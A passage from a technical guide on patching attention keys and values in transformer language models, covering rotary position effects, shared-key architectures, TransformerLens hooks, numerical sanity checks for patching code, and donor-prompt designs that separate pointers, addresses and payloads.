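Replacing the input gives the same key as replacing the projected vector if the donor's whole input goes into the key projection and nowhere else, because the model then applies the same matrix to the same vector as in the donor run. The two methods differ if the new input also reaches the query and value projections, as it does when an experimenter overwrites the residual stream. They also differ if only part of the input changes, such as the part that one earlier head wrote. The key is then a mixture of the two runs, which replacing the whole projected key can't produce. The same rules apply to values, except that values usually aren't transformed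 further after the projection.

Key normalisation divides a key by its overall size and then scales each coordinate by a learned factor. Models in the Qwen3 family do this to both queries and keys. A complete replacement has the same effect before or after normalisation, because the donor's key goes through the same calculation in either run. The effect of a partial edit depends on which side of normalisation it is made. Doubling a key before normalisation leaves the scores essentially unchanged, while doubling it afterwards doubles them. Moving a key a quarter of the way towards the donor's also gives different results before and after this step.

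The rotation (the rotary position embedding described earlier) matters whenever the donor and recipient tokens sit at different positions. Its angles are proportional to the position. If $R_j$ is the rotation for position $j$, the score before scaling is

$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens but not on their absolute positions. Now suppose the donor's key comes from position $d$ and replaces the key at position $j$. If the experimenter stored it before rotation, the recipient run rotates it for position $j$. If the experimenter stored it after rotation, it keeps the rotation for position $d$:

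$$\text{stored before: } q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k'_d \qquad\qquad \text{stored after: } q_i^\top R_{d-i}\, k'_d$$

For example, suppose a donor key from position 9 replaces the key at position 12 and is read from position 20. The donor key behaves like that of a token 8 positions back if it was stored before rotation, but like that of a token 11 positions back if it was stored afterwards, even though the value paired with it still comes from position 12.

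How much a shift in position matters depends on how fast each pair of coordinates turns. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studies ESM2-8M, a small model of protein sequences whose fastest pair turns by one radian per position. A shift of three positions turns that pair through about 172 degrees, so if the query and key were aligned in it, its contribution to the score would change sign and stay almost the same size. The slowest pair takes roughly 20,000 positions to complete a turn, so the same shift has almost no effect on it.

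Jedryszek and Crook's May 2026 preprint directly compares patches made before and after rotation, although its reported results are for queries. Most proteins start with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is hidden. For this prediction it relies mainly on one head in the last layer, which reads from the special token at the start of the sequence. The first position was hidden in the donor run and a later one in the recipient run. Methionine became the top prediction in 34% of cases when the patch replaced only the query's content, in 1% when it replaced only the rotation, and in 93% when it replaced the fully rotated query, which combines the donor's content and rotation.

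The fully rotated query worked far better than either part alone, so an experimenter who stored only the unrotated query would have underestimated how much of the effect passed through the query. Rotated queries and keys enter the score symmetrically, so the same problem can arise with keys. But the size of the effect may be unusual, because the donor and recipient runs were designed to differ in position and the study covers only one model, with 8 million parameters.

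A difference in rotation matters only if it changes the distance between a query and a key. When Jedryszek and Crook shifted both by the same number of positions, the result changed by less than 0.00002. But a patch that replaces only the keys leaves the queries where they were, so it can change that distance. If the prompts are aligned token by token, the positions match, and keys stored before or after rotation give the same answer. If the positions can't match, a key stored before rotation is the right choice for testing the token's content, while one stored after rotation also tests the effect of the token's old position.

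### When several heads share keys and values

In the original transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention, which many newer models use, gives each head its own queries but lets several heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when the model generates text, since it has to store fewer keys and values for each earlier token. The three models in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* all work this way:

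| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value groups per layer | Heads per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 32 | 8 | 4 |

Overwriting one key in Llama 3.1-8B therefore changes the scores of four heads. If the answer changes, the experimenter can't tell which of the four was responsible.

Gandikota and colleagues solve this by recomputing the scores of one query head at a time. The chosen head compares its query with the donor's keys, while the other three heads in the group continue to use the recipient's. This gives a separate result for each head, but it also creates a state that no ordinary prompt could produce, because the four heads normally share the same keys. That is acceptable if the aim is to divide an effect among heads, but the results may not predict what would happen if the shared key changed.

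Patching the whole group avoids this artificial state and takes fewer runs. Gandikota and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, for example, has 1,152 query heads but only 288 key-value groups. But two heads in a group can have opposite effects, and the group patch would show only their net effect. Because heads in the same layer compute their outputs independently, the group patch changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of the changes from patching each head separately. The effects on the final answer may not add up in the same way, since later layers are not linear.

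*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids the problem by using output patches, which affect one head at a time. These were enough to identify which heads carry a rule and to test whether their outputs still work in a prompt with fewer examples, but they don't show whether the keys or the values carried the rule.

A more cautious option is to make no claim about shared keys and values for single heads. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in a related experiment in *Weight Patching*. They copied learned parameters (the "weights" of the title, not attention weights) from a fine-tuned model into its base model and kept the prompt the same. For each head, they copied only the query and output matrices, because copying a shared key or value matrix would have altered other heads too. This keeps the results specific to one head, but the test can't detect changes that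 fine-tuning made to the keys or values, so a low score doesn't rule them out.

### When keys and values come from one compressed vector

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, links keys and values even more closely. For each token, the model first compresses the residual stream into a short vector $c_j$. It then expands that vector into a key and a value for every head. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, give the steps for one head as follows:

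$$c_j = \text{norm}(W_D x_j), \qquad k_j^{\text{content}} = W_{UK}\, c_j, \qquad v_j = W_{UV}\, c_j$$

$$k_j^{\text{position}} = R_j W_{KR}\, x_j, \qquad k_j = \big[k_j^{\text{content}};\, k_j^{\text{position}}\big]$$

The full key joins a content part, computed from $c_j$, to a rotated part, computed directly from the residual stream. Replacing $c_j$ changes the value and the content part of the key, but the rotated part still comes from the recipient. The result is therefore neither a key-only patch nor a complete joint patch.

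A key-only patch is still possible after the expansion, where the key and value are separate vectors. The experimenter computes the scores with the donor's full key and averages the recipient's values. Some fast implementations never compute the expanded keys, because the content score can be rewritten:

$$q_i \cdot (W_{UK}\, c_j) = (W_{UK}^\top q_i) \cdot c_j$$

In that case, the experimenter can keep two versions of the compressed vector, using the donor's for the scores and the recipient's for the values. To patch the whole key, the experimenter must also replace the recipient's rotated part with the donor's. The two rotated parts can differ even when the prompts are aligned, because they depend on the residual stream as well as on the position.

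Measurements from one small model suggest what a patch on $c_j$ would carry. S, Sojitra and Chauhan trained a 114-million-parameter model with this design and tried to predict from its internal vectors which of 16 position ranges each token was in. In layer 12, a simple classifier was right 21.7% of the time when it used the compressed vector and 37.2% when it used the residual stream, compared with about 6% for guessing. The compressed vector's accuracy is more than three times the chance level, which suggests that it keeps some information about position, although S and colleagues conclude that it holds content and discards position. They did not copy activations between runs, so the study doesn't show whether this information affects the model's answers.

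### What TransformerLens provides

Version 3 of TransformerLens works with more than 50 model architectures. It wraps the original code from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, whereas earlier versions reimplemented each architecture. The library attaches hooks to the model, which are points where an experimenter's function can read or overwrite an activation. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate hooks for queries, keys and values. Those most useful for key and value patches in layer `i` are:

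| Activation | Hook |
|---|---|
| Input to the key projection | `blocks.{i}.attn.k.hook_in` |
| Projected key | `blocks.{i}.attn.k.hook_out` |
| Input to the value projection | `blocks.{i}.attn.v.hook_in` |
| Projected value | `blocks.{i}.attn.v.hook_out` |
| Scores before the softmax | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_attn_scores` |
| Attention weights | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_pattern` |

The projected-key hook comes before the rotation, and the page lists no separate hook for the rotated key. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in a single multiplication, so replacing the input to that multiplication changes all three. The library provides separate hooks for the query, key and value outputs of such models.

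The older names `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input` still work, but the activation they refer to depends on the model and settings. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens places them on the residual stream before normalisation, except in OLMo 2 and models like BERT, which normalise at a different point. DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 don't offer these separate inputs because they use latent attention.

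Compatibility mode can also change the stored values. Some models add a constant vector, or bias, to every value, and this mode moves it into the bias of the output matrix. An ordinary run gives the same output either way because the attention weights sum to one, so adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to their weighted average. But if the experimenter stores donor values in one mode and patches them into a recipient run in the other, the constant is left out or added twice, so both runs should use the same settings.

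The library also has functions that patch every head at every position in turn, with source code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025). A full search over keys takes 2,160 runs for a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small. The functions overwrite a key or value for every later reading position. They also count query heads, which can cause problems if the model has fewer sets of keys and values than query heads.

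Whether keys and values can be patched separately for each query head depends on how the library stores them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that TransformerLens copies the key and value matrices for each query head, which would allow separate patches. But TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* describes key and value activations with one slot per key-value group. An experimenter can check by printing the activation's shape. For Llama 3.1-8B, 32 slots would mean a separate key for each query head, and 8 would mean that each patch affects a group of four query heads.

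Even when heads share keys, these hooks allow a key-only patch for one head at one reading position, using two recipient runs. In the first, the experimenter overwrites the group's keys with the donor's and saves the chosen head's attention weights at the reading position. In the second, the experimenter leaves the keys unchanged and replaces only that row of attention weights with the saved one. The saved row contains the weights a key-only patch requires because the model computed it from the recipient's query and the donor's keys, with normalisation and rotation already applied.

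## Checking that the patch changes only what it should

A faulty patch rarely causes a crash. If the code shifts every position by one, or overwrites the keys of four heads instead of one, the model still runs and gives a plausible logit difference, so experimenters need to test the code before trusting its results. The natural order is to start with tests of the unpatched model and work up to the full algebra, because a failure is easier to trace when the simpler tests have passed.

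### The instrumented model with no patch

To patch keys and values separately, experimenters often replace the model's attention routine with one they can interrupt. They should first run this version without a patch and compare its logits with the original model's on the same prompts. The logits should match up to rounding error. A larger difference means the new routine leaves something out, such as a bias, the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ or part of the mask that hides later positions. Any patch would then act on a slightly different model from the one being studied.

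Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran this test on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and picks one of several options. On 48 inputs, their version's logits differed from the ordinary model's by at most $6 \times 10^{-5}$, and the top option was always the same. Gandikota and colleagues also had to test their reuse of stored keys and values for the image. With no patch, this reuse reproduced an ordinary run's letter scores to within $7 \times 10^{-5}$.

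### Where the small differences come from

These differences are nonzero because computers round after almost every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A language model adds up millions of products, and two programs that implement the same formula may add them in different orders.

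The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, while bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many models run by default, has two or three. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can move a logit of 20 by about 0.06. That is more than half the average effect of replacing one record's keys and values at layer 21 in Huang and colleagues' retrieval task. Khan's, Gandikota's and Huang's groups all ran their patches in 32-bit precision. The latter two also switched off TensorFloat-32, a setting on Nvidia chips that speeds up multiplication by dropping some of the digits of 32-bit numbers.

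Fused attention routines are another source of drift. They process a row of scores in blocks and rescale a running total, while an eager routine computes the whole row at once. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but their results can differ in the last digits. Some libraries switch from a fused to an eager routine when the experimenter requests the attention weights, so recording the weights can slightly change the output. The donor run, the unpatched recipient run and the patched run should all use the same routine.

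Batching has a similar effect. Experimenters often process many patched copies of a prompt at once, and the hardware may add numbers in a different order for a batch of 25 than for a single prompt. In their first experiment on joint patches, Huang and colleagues found that running an unpatched prompt in a batch instead of alone changed its logit difference by up to $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. They therefore ran each of 32 prompts as a batch of 24 patched copies and one unpatched copy, and measured each patch against the unpatched copy in its batch.

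The drift was tiny compared with the average effect of a joint patch in that experiment (0.08), but it can matter when the quantity being measured is smaller. In the later sweep over two models, the largest drift was $1.14 \times 10^{-5}$, while the average error of the best prediction in one setting was only $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$. Without a control in each batch, drift could have hidden how accurate that prediction was.

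The right tolerance depends on the test. Huang and colleagues allowed a discrepancy of $2 \times 10^{-10}$ when checking their formulas in 64-bit arithmetic, and an absolute discrepancy of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ when checking agreement with the running model in 32-bit arithmetic. The stricter test can expose a small mistake in the algebra that 32-bit rounding would hide. For a patch's effect on the answer, it is useful to compare the drift with the smallest effect the experimenter wants to report.

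### Patching a run with its own activations

In a self-patch, the experimenter stores the recipient run's keys or values and writes them back into the same run. When the patched and unpatched runs use the same code, precision and batch shape, the difference between them should be exactly zero, because every operation receives the same numbers. Khan and colleagues report a difference of 0.0, though they patched the residual stream rather than keys or values.

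A self-patch catches errors in how the code stores and restores an activation. If the code saves a key after rotation and writes it back before rotation, the model rotates the key twice and the output changes. The output also changes if the code reads from one head and writes to another, or mixes up the axes for heads and positions. If the output differs only by an amount typical of rounding, the likely cause is a change of routine, precision or batch shape between the two runs.

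The comparison run should pass through the same code as the patched one. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) passes hidden states between a base model and a model trained from it. For the runs that mix no states, it installs hooks that do nothing, so any side effect of the hooks appears in both runs being compared. The study also recomputes each run from the start of the prompt with the key-value cache turned off. Otherwise, later layers could read keys and values cached before the patch.

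### Why a self-patch is not enough

A hook that never fires also passes the self-patch test, and so does one that fires but changes nothing. In Python, this is an easy mistake to make:

```
def broken_hook(k):
    k = donor_k              # only renames a local variable

def working_hook(k):
    k = k.clone()
    k[:, S] = donor_k[:, S]
    return k                 # hands the edited tensor back to the model
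```

The first function runs without an error, but the model still uses the original key. Every patch made with this function will therefore have an effect of exactly zero, which an experimenter might take as evidence that the head doesn't use its keys.

A self-patch can miss other faults even when the hook works. If the code reads and writes at the same wrong position, head, or layer, it puts back what was already there. Code that adds the value effect $\Delta_V$ to the head's existing output can also hide an error. The old and new values are equal in a self-patch, so $\Delta_V$ is zero even if the code uses the wrong attention weights.

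The experimenter should read back the edited tensor from the patched run at the last point before the model uses it. It should equal the donor's tensor at the chosen positions and the recipient's everywhere else. Printing the text of the tokens at those positions catches off-by-one errors that comparing numbers would miss. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) copy the keys and values of a whole line of text between prompts. Their code first asserts that the line occupies the same positions in both prompts and that the text before the question has the same length.

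Reading back shows that the new numbers are in place. A patch with a known, large effect shows that the model uses them. Zeros are convenient for this:

- With every value set to zero, the head's weighted average must be zero.
- With every key set to zero, every score is zero, so a head that can read 20 positions must give each a weight of 0.05. (This assumes that the model adds nothing to the scores after the dot product.)

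If the attention weights don't change after the second edit, the model has computed its scores from another copy of the keys. Both tests have an exact expected result inside the head, so they are more useful than looking for a large change in the logits, which almost any damage to the model can cause.

Wu and Shomali ran a test of this kind on a mask. Their prompts describe the contents of several boxes and then give an instruction to swap the contents of two of them. The mask was meant to hide the descriptions from the question but leave the instruction visible. With the mask on, the unmodified models named the right item at most 6% of the time, but still named a box from the instruction in all 32 test cases. When the mask covered the instruction too, their accuracy at naming a box fell to about chance. The mask had therefore hidden the descriptions without blocking the instruction.

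In one recorded example, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for a short piece of code, and its answer failed all six checks. With a do-nothing edit installed, the model produced the same answer token for token. With an edit that multiplied the odds of attending to one token by 64, it produced code that passed all six. The example shows that the tool can leave the model's output unchanged and can also change it, but it gives no success rate because Huang and colleagues selected the case for having worked.

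It is also possible to write in different numbers and expect no change in the answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* patched donor keys and values from the position of a digit that belongs to one variable in the problem. The answer moved towards the donor's when the donor prompt differed in that variable, but not when it differed only in one of the other two. A self-patch can't test this, because it never introduces a foreign activation. (Whether the effect belongs to the chosen heads in particular is a separate matter, which calls for a comparison with random heads.)

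Hooks can also run too often. When a model generates text, it processes the whole prompt and then runs again for each new token, calling the hook each time. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) lets the patched model generate up to 4,096 tokens, so its hook checks the length of the input and edits only the pass over the prompt. Without this check, the hook would have written activations from the prompt onto every generated token.

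A patch can also carry over into the next run if the code edits a shared store of keys and values in place. Huang and colleagues gave each patched copy its own store. Rerunning the unpatched prompt after a series of patches is a quick way to detect such leaks, since its logits should be the same as before.

### What must stay the same inside the layer

The next tests compare tensors inside the patched layer with the same tensors in the unpatched recipient run. Comparing only the logits isn't enough, because a large error in a head with little influence on the answer can leave them within the tolerance.

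Each row of attention weights must sum to one, as Khan and colleagues confirmed for every head in their model. A row that sums to 0.93 usually means the code changed some weights after the softmax, or recomputed the softmax over only the patched positions and pasted in the result. In a left-to-right model, positions after the reading position should have a weight of exactly zero. Weights can pass both tests and still be wrong, since a softmax over the wrong scores also sums to one.

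After a value-only patch, the head's attention weights should exactly match the recipient's. If they differ, the patch also changed the queries or keys. A common cause is patching too early, for example at the shared input in GPT-2 or the compressed vector in DeepSeek's models. The test applies only to the patched layer, because heads in later layers receive a changed residual stream and their weights may change even when the patch is correct.

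A key-only patch should leave the values in its layer identical, along with the outputs of the other heads in that layer. If three neighbouring heads have changed too, the model probably uses grouped-query attention and the code has overwritten a shared key. If the experimenter meant to patch the whole group in Llama 3.1-8B, the outputs of its four heads can change while those of the other 28 heads in the layer should stay identical.

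The patched head needs a closer look, because its weights can move even at positions whose keys the patch left alone. But if the key at neither position $j$ nor position $m$ has changed, the ratio of their weights can't change either:

$$\frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{im}} = e^{s_{ij} - s_{im}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}}$$

This test works with libraries that return attention weights but not scores. If the ratio changes, the patch has altered a key it should have left alone or has changed the query.

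In a left-to-right model, a patch can't change activations at positions before the first edited one, in any layer. If the new key takes effect only at the final token, activations at every earlier position should stay identical. A change at an earlier position suggests an off-by-one index, padding that has shifted a shorter prompt within a batch, or a missing causal mask. This test doesn't apply to encoders such as Laya, in which every token can read the tokens on both sides. In those models, only activations in the layers before the patch must stay the same.

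### Rebuilding the donor's output and the four combinations

After checking for unwanted changes, the experimenter can test the query, key and value patches together. They replace the head's query at one reading position, and its keys and values at every attended position, with those from the donor run. The head's output at that reading position must then equal its output in the donor run, because it depends on nothing else.

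The test catches faults that leave the attention weights looking normal, such as a value bias that TransformerLens has moved in only one of the two runs. It also catches query heads assigned to the wrong key-value groups and donor keys with the wrong rotation. The test only needs to replace keys and values at positions where the donor's and recipient's differ.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) patches the queries, keys and values of a layer one at a time, in pairs and all three together. Comparing the triple patch with an output patch of the same heads then takes only one more run. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports a similar test on a larger scale, which splits the effect of a transplanted state into a part that passes through the attention heads and a part that goes around them. Combining the two parts reproduced the full transplant exactly.

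The final test runs the head with all four combinations of old and new keys and values. The experimenter uses the saved tensors to calculate the output that the earlier algebra predicts for each combination, and compares it with the head's actual output. For the runs with new keys, the calculation should recompute the attention weights from the recipient's query and the donor's keys. Reusing the weights saved by the patching code could hide a mistake in that code. One likely mistake is copying the donor run's attention weights, which turns the key-only patch into a weight patch. Both patches give the same result when the donor and recipient queries are equal, so the test needs at least one pair of prompts with different queries.

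The prompts should also produce a sizeable interaction term. In the example with Ann's and Bob's swapped records, the unpatched output was 1.6 and each separate patch gave −1.6. Code that built the joint patch by adding the separate effects would return −4.8 instead of the correct 1.6. An output of −4.8 is impossible here because the head's values are all 2 or −2, and an average of them must lie between those numbers.

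Huang and colleagues made the most detailed published comparison of this kind. In their first experiment, all 9,504 recorded checks on the patches passed, as did 1,729 checks before the run. They recalculated each prediction from the saved tensors in 64-bit arithmetic and matched the original to within $3 \times 10^{-15}$. They also compared the calculated change in the layer's attention output with the change in the running model, weighting both by their influence on the answer. The two weighted changes differed by at most $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

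| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented model, no patch | Logits match the ordinary model up to rounding | Missing bias, scaling or mask |
| Self-patch | Exactly zero change with the same code and batch shape | Double rotation, mixed-up heads or axes |
| Read back the edited tensor | Donor's numbers at the chosen positions, recipient's elsewhere | Silent hook, wrong position |
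| All keys or all values set to zero | Equal weights, or zero head output | Model uses another copy of the tensor |
| Sum of each attention row | 1, up to rounding | Edit after the softmax, incomplete softmax |
| Value-only patch | Attention weights in the layer identical | Edit also reaches queries or keys |
| Key-only patch | Values and other heads in the layer identical | Overwritten key shared by a group |
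| Positions before the edit | Identical in every layer | Index error, padding, missing mask |
| Donor queries, keys and values together | Donor's head output, up to rounding | Wrong group, rotation or bias |
| Four key and value combinations | Outputs match the algebra, up to rounding | Copied donor weights, missing interaction |

### States the model never enters by itself

A patch can pass all of these tests and still put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. In an ordinary run, the key and the value at a position come from the same residual stream vector. A key-only patch pairs a key computed from the donor's vector with a value computed from the recipient's, and there may be no single vector that produces both.

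Patching keys but not values can create a combination that no residual stream vector could produce. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 768 numbers, from which the 12 heads of a layer compute keys with 768 numbers in total and values with another 768. If the key matrices together lose no information, the full set of keys determines the vector, which in turn determines the values. Donor keys in all 12 heads are then incompatible with the recipient's values unless the two runs had the same values anyway. A single head has only 64 numbers in its key and 64 in its value, so some vector could well produce the mixture, though there may be no text that would lead the model to that vector.

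*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves a related result for patches that replace some coordinates of a vector. A key-only patch is of this kind if the key and value are joined into one vector, since it replaces the first half. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from some centre, with one state 0.9 away along the first axis and another 0.9 away along the second. Taking the first coordinate from the first state and the second coordinate from the other gives a point about 1.27 from the centre, outside the natural region. The paper shows that, under its assumptions, patching enough pairs of states is guaranteed to produce such points.

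An unnatural pair inside the head doesn't necessarily disrupt the rest of the model, because later layers receive only the head's output, not the key or the attention weights at the patched reading position. In the swapped-records example, the key-only patch gives −1.6, which the head would also produce for the ordinary prompt "Ann: no. Bob: yes." If the donor's keys had instead split the attention equally between the records, the output would have been 0, which a head that always picks one record might never produce in normal use. It is therefore reasonable to also compare the patched output with the head's outputs on many ordinary prompts.

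*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, automates this comparison. It records each component's activations on ordinary inputs and measures the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and their average, which accounts for how much each coordinate normally varies and how the coordinates vary together. The library flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmless if the patch has less than 10% of the original effect and as suspect otherwise.

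The threshold should depend on the number of coordinates, because typical distances grow with it. If a head's output has 64 coordinates that follow a normal distribution, an ordinary output lies at a distance of about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. Testing the keys and values separately would rarely flag anything, because each comes from an ordinary run and looks normal by itself. The test would have to examine the keys and values together, or the head's output.

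A patch may give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting harmful interventions, using cases where the truth is known. It cites an earlier finding that patching part of an activation can succeed by activating a dormant pathway parallel to the one the model normally uses. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. The exactness tests would not reveal it, because every number in the patched layer would be exactly what the experimenter intended.

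## Donor prompts that give each patch its own predicted answer

Even when the code is correct, a changed answer shows only that the patched keys or values mattered, not what information they held. An experimenter can often find out by writing the two prompts so that each kind of information the patch might carry would lead the model to a different word. The model's answer then indicates which kind the patch carried.

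### Addresses, pointers and payloads

To predict those words, the experimenter needs a hypothesis about what a model stores at each token. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) develops one by studying how Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

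According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID that marks whether it came first or second of its kind. Attention heads copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, other heads copy the same IDs to the final token, where they form a pointer. A later head at the final token computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the head attends there, and the value carries the payload, which is other information stored at "coffee", to the final token. They call this mechanism a lookback.

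The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question. The first fetches the drink's ordering ID, which is "second" in this story. The model then uses that ID as the pointer for another lookback, which fetches the word "coffee".

To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote donor stories in which Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his bottle, and both drinks are new. The right answer is "tea", the first drink in the story. They copied the residual vector at the final token into the recipient run, one layer at a time. The model should output "tea" if the vector held the finished answer, or "beer", which is wrong for both prompts, if it held only the pointer to the first drink. The patch consistently gave "beer" in layers 34 to 52 and "tea" in all 80 test cases after layer 56. The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56.

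The address and the payload are harder to separate because they share one residual vector at the drink's token. For this test, the donor prompt was the recipient's story with its two sentences in reverse order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the donor run. The answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38. The vector at "beer" now held the address of the second character and object, which the model looked up when asked about Carla.

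This patch also moved the payload. According to the study, moving the address alone would have given the same answer, because the model would have found "beer", retrieved the ordering ID stored there and used it to return to "beer". A key-only patch could test the address separately, but the study patched whole residual vectors, or subspaces of them, rather than keys and values.

A lookback depends on a match between the pointer and the address, so changing both together can leave the answer unchanged. Prakash and colleagues swapped the vectors at the character and object names, where the ordering IDs originate, with little effect. When they also held the vectors at the two drinks at their original values, the pointers changed but the addresses did not, and the answer flipped. A null result from a patch early in the model therefore doesn't show that later queries and keys ignore the patched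 information.

### Answers that copying can't produce

The "beer" result is persuasive because the donor run never produces that word, so the patch can't have copied it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) applies the same idea to a task in which the model must name the larger of two numbers. Suppose the donor prompt contains 80 and 50, and the recipient prompt contains 20 and 50. Without a patch, the recipient run gives 50. A patch that copies the donor's larger number should give 80, while a patch that carries only the position of the larger number should give 20. The patched model named the smaller number in its own prompt, so the patch had changed which number it treated as the maximum. The study scores its patches by comparing the logits of 20 and 50, because copying the 80 can't raise the logit of 20.

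Another way to rule out copying is to use a donor with unrelated words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a donor prompt that follows the same rule as the usual donor but draws its words from a separate random sample. If an output patch from this donor still helps the recipient run, the helpful part can't depend on particular words.

### Six letters for six kinds of information

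Gandikota and colleagues combine this design with separate patches of queries, keys and values. In their panel task, where Qwen3-VL-8B names the letter inside a given shape, donor and recipient prompts use the same four shapes in different orders, eight different letters and different questions. The following pair, made up for illustration, meets their conditions:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
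|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | Letter in the star? |
| Donor | circle, E | square, F | heart, G | star, H | Letter in the heart? |

Without a patch, the recipient run gives A and the donor run gives G. Each kind of information that a patch could move predicts its own letter:

| What the patch moves | Answer | Where the letter comes from |
|---|---|---|
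| Nothing | A | The recipient's star |
| The request | B | The recipient's heart, because the donor prompt asks about the heart |
| The resolved location | C | The recipient's panel 3, where the donor run found its answer |
| The layout | D | The recipient's panel 4, where the star sits in the donor's image |
| The finished answer | G | The donor's heart |
| The picture's content at the recipient's location | E | The donor's panel 1 |

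A logit difference between A and G would hide most of these distinctions because it compares only two of the six letters. It might barely change when a patch switches the answer from A to D.

Gandikota and colleagues kept a pair only if the model answered both questions correctly without a patch. They also dropped the letters Q, O, I, L and J, which the model tended to misread. In an early test with the full alphabet, most of the model's wrong answers were letters that weren't in the image, and such an error after a patch could look like a failed prediction. After each patch, they took the most likely next token from the whole vocabulary, not just the predicted letters.

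They first replaced whole residual vectors at the colon in "Answer:", the last token before the model's reply. In the example, the model would keep its own answer, A, with patches from any layer up to 20, a result seen in at least 99.6% of cases. With patches from layers 23 to 29 it would answer C, a result that peaked at 78.6% at layer 24, and from layer 30 on it would answer G, as happened in at least 95% of cases. The vector thus held a location first and a letter only in later layers, much as the final token in the story about drinks held a pointer before a word.

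### Queries and keys that find the panel

The model finds the location earlier, at the word that names the shape, using what Gandikota and colleagues call binding heads. Patching donor queries into eight heads at this word mostly transferred the donor's request, which gives B in the example. Patching in donor image keys mostly transferred the donor's layout, which gives D. Patching both together mostly transferred the donor's resolved location, which gives C because the donor's heart is in panel 3.

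A patch that copied over an already computed location would also give C, so getting C doesn't by itself show whether the patched queries and keys already held the answer. Patching them separately helps rule this out, because the queries alone mostly gave B and the keys alone mostly gave D.

The queries moved the location instead of the request in 8.1% of cases. The model computes the location at this word while these heads are running, so some later heads compute their queries from a residual stream that already contains part of the result. When Gandikota and colleagues favored heads whose queries moved the request more than the location, they needed 128 heads. The queries from these heads moved the request in 94.5% of cases and the location in none.

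Patching values from the donor image into the 16 binding heads almost always left the answer unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the values carrying only a panel's location. The key-only result supports this explanation. Redirecting a head's attention to another panel changes the head's output only if the two panels have different values. That difference can't be the shape or the letter, because the donor image changed both without affecting the answer.

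The values aren't fully interchangeable, however. In the ten heads used for the combined query and key patch, patching in only the donor image values left the answer unchanged in 96.8% of cases. But adding them to the donor queries and keys lowered the share of answers that followed the donor's location from 95.0% to 82.6%, a drop that testing the values alone would mostly have missed.

### Values that carry an address

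The location still has to travel from the shape word to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this step to 16 relay heads at the colon. When these heads used donor values from the text after the image but kept the recipient's attention weights, they moved the location in 87.5% of cases. Patching in donor queries left the answer unchanged in 86.9% of cases, and patching in donor keys left it unchanged in 99.2%.

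Most of the location information came from the shape word. Patching in donor values at that word alone moved the answer to C in 47.3% of cases. Patching the next token, a question mark, did so in 9.9%, and no other text token did so in more than 0.2%. The drop from 87.5% to 47.3% suggests that the model spreads the location over several tokens before reading it at the colon.

The donor prompt also asks a different question about a different image, so its values could contain other information that changes the answer. To rule this out, Gandikota and colleagues ran the recipient prompt with only the binding heads' outputs replaced by the donor's. They then used this run as the donor for the relay heads in an unmodified recipient run. The answer followed the original donor's location in 89.0% of cases. In the reverse test, they kept the binding-head patch and restored the recipient's original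 values in the relay heads. The model gave the recipient's original answer in 99.8% of cases.

These results are another reason to be wary of summarising keys as "where" and values as "what". The relay heads' values hold a location, which a later head uses to direct its attention. In lookback terms, the payload of one step becomes the pointer for the next. A value-only patch in one layer can therefore redirect attention in a later layer.

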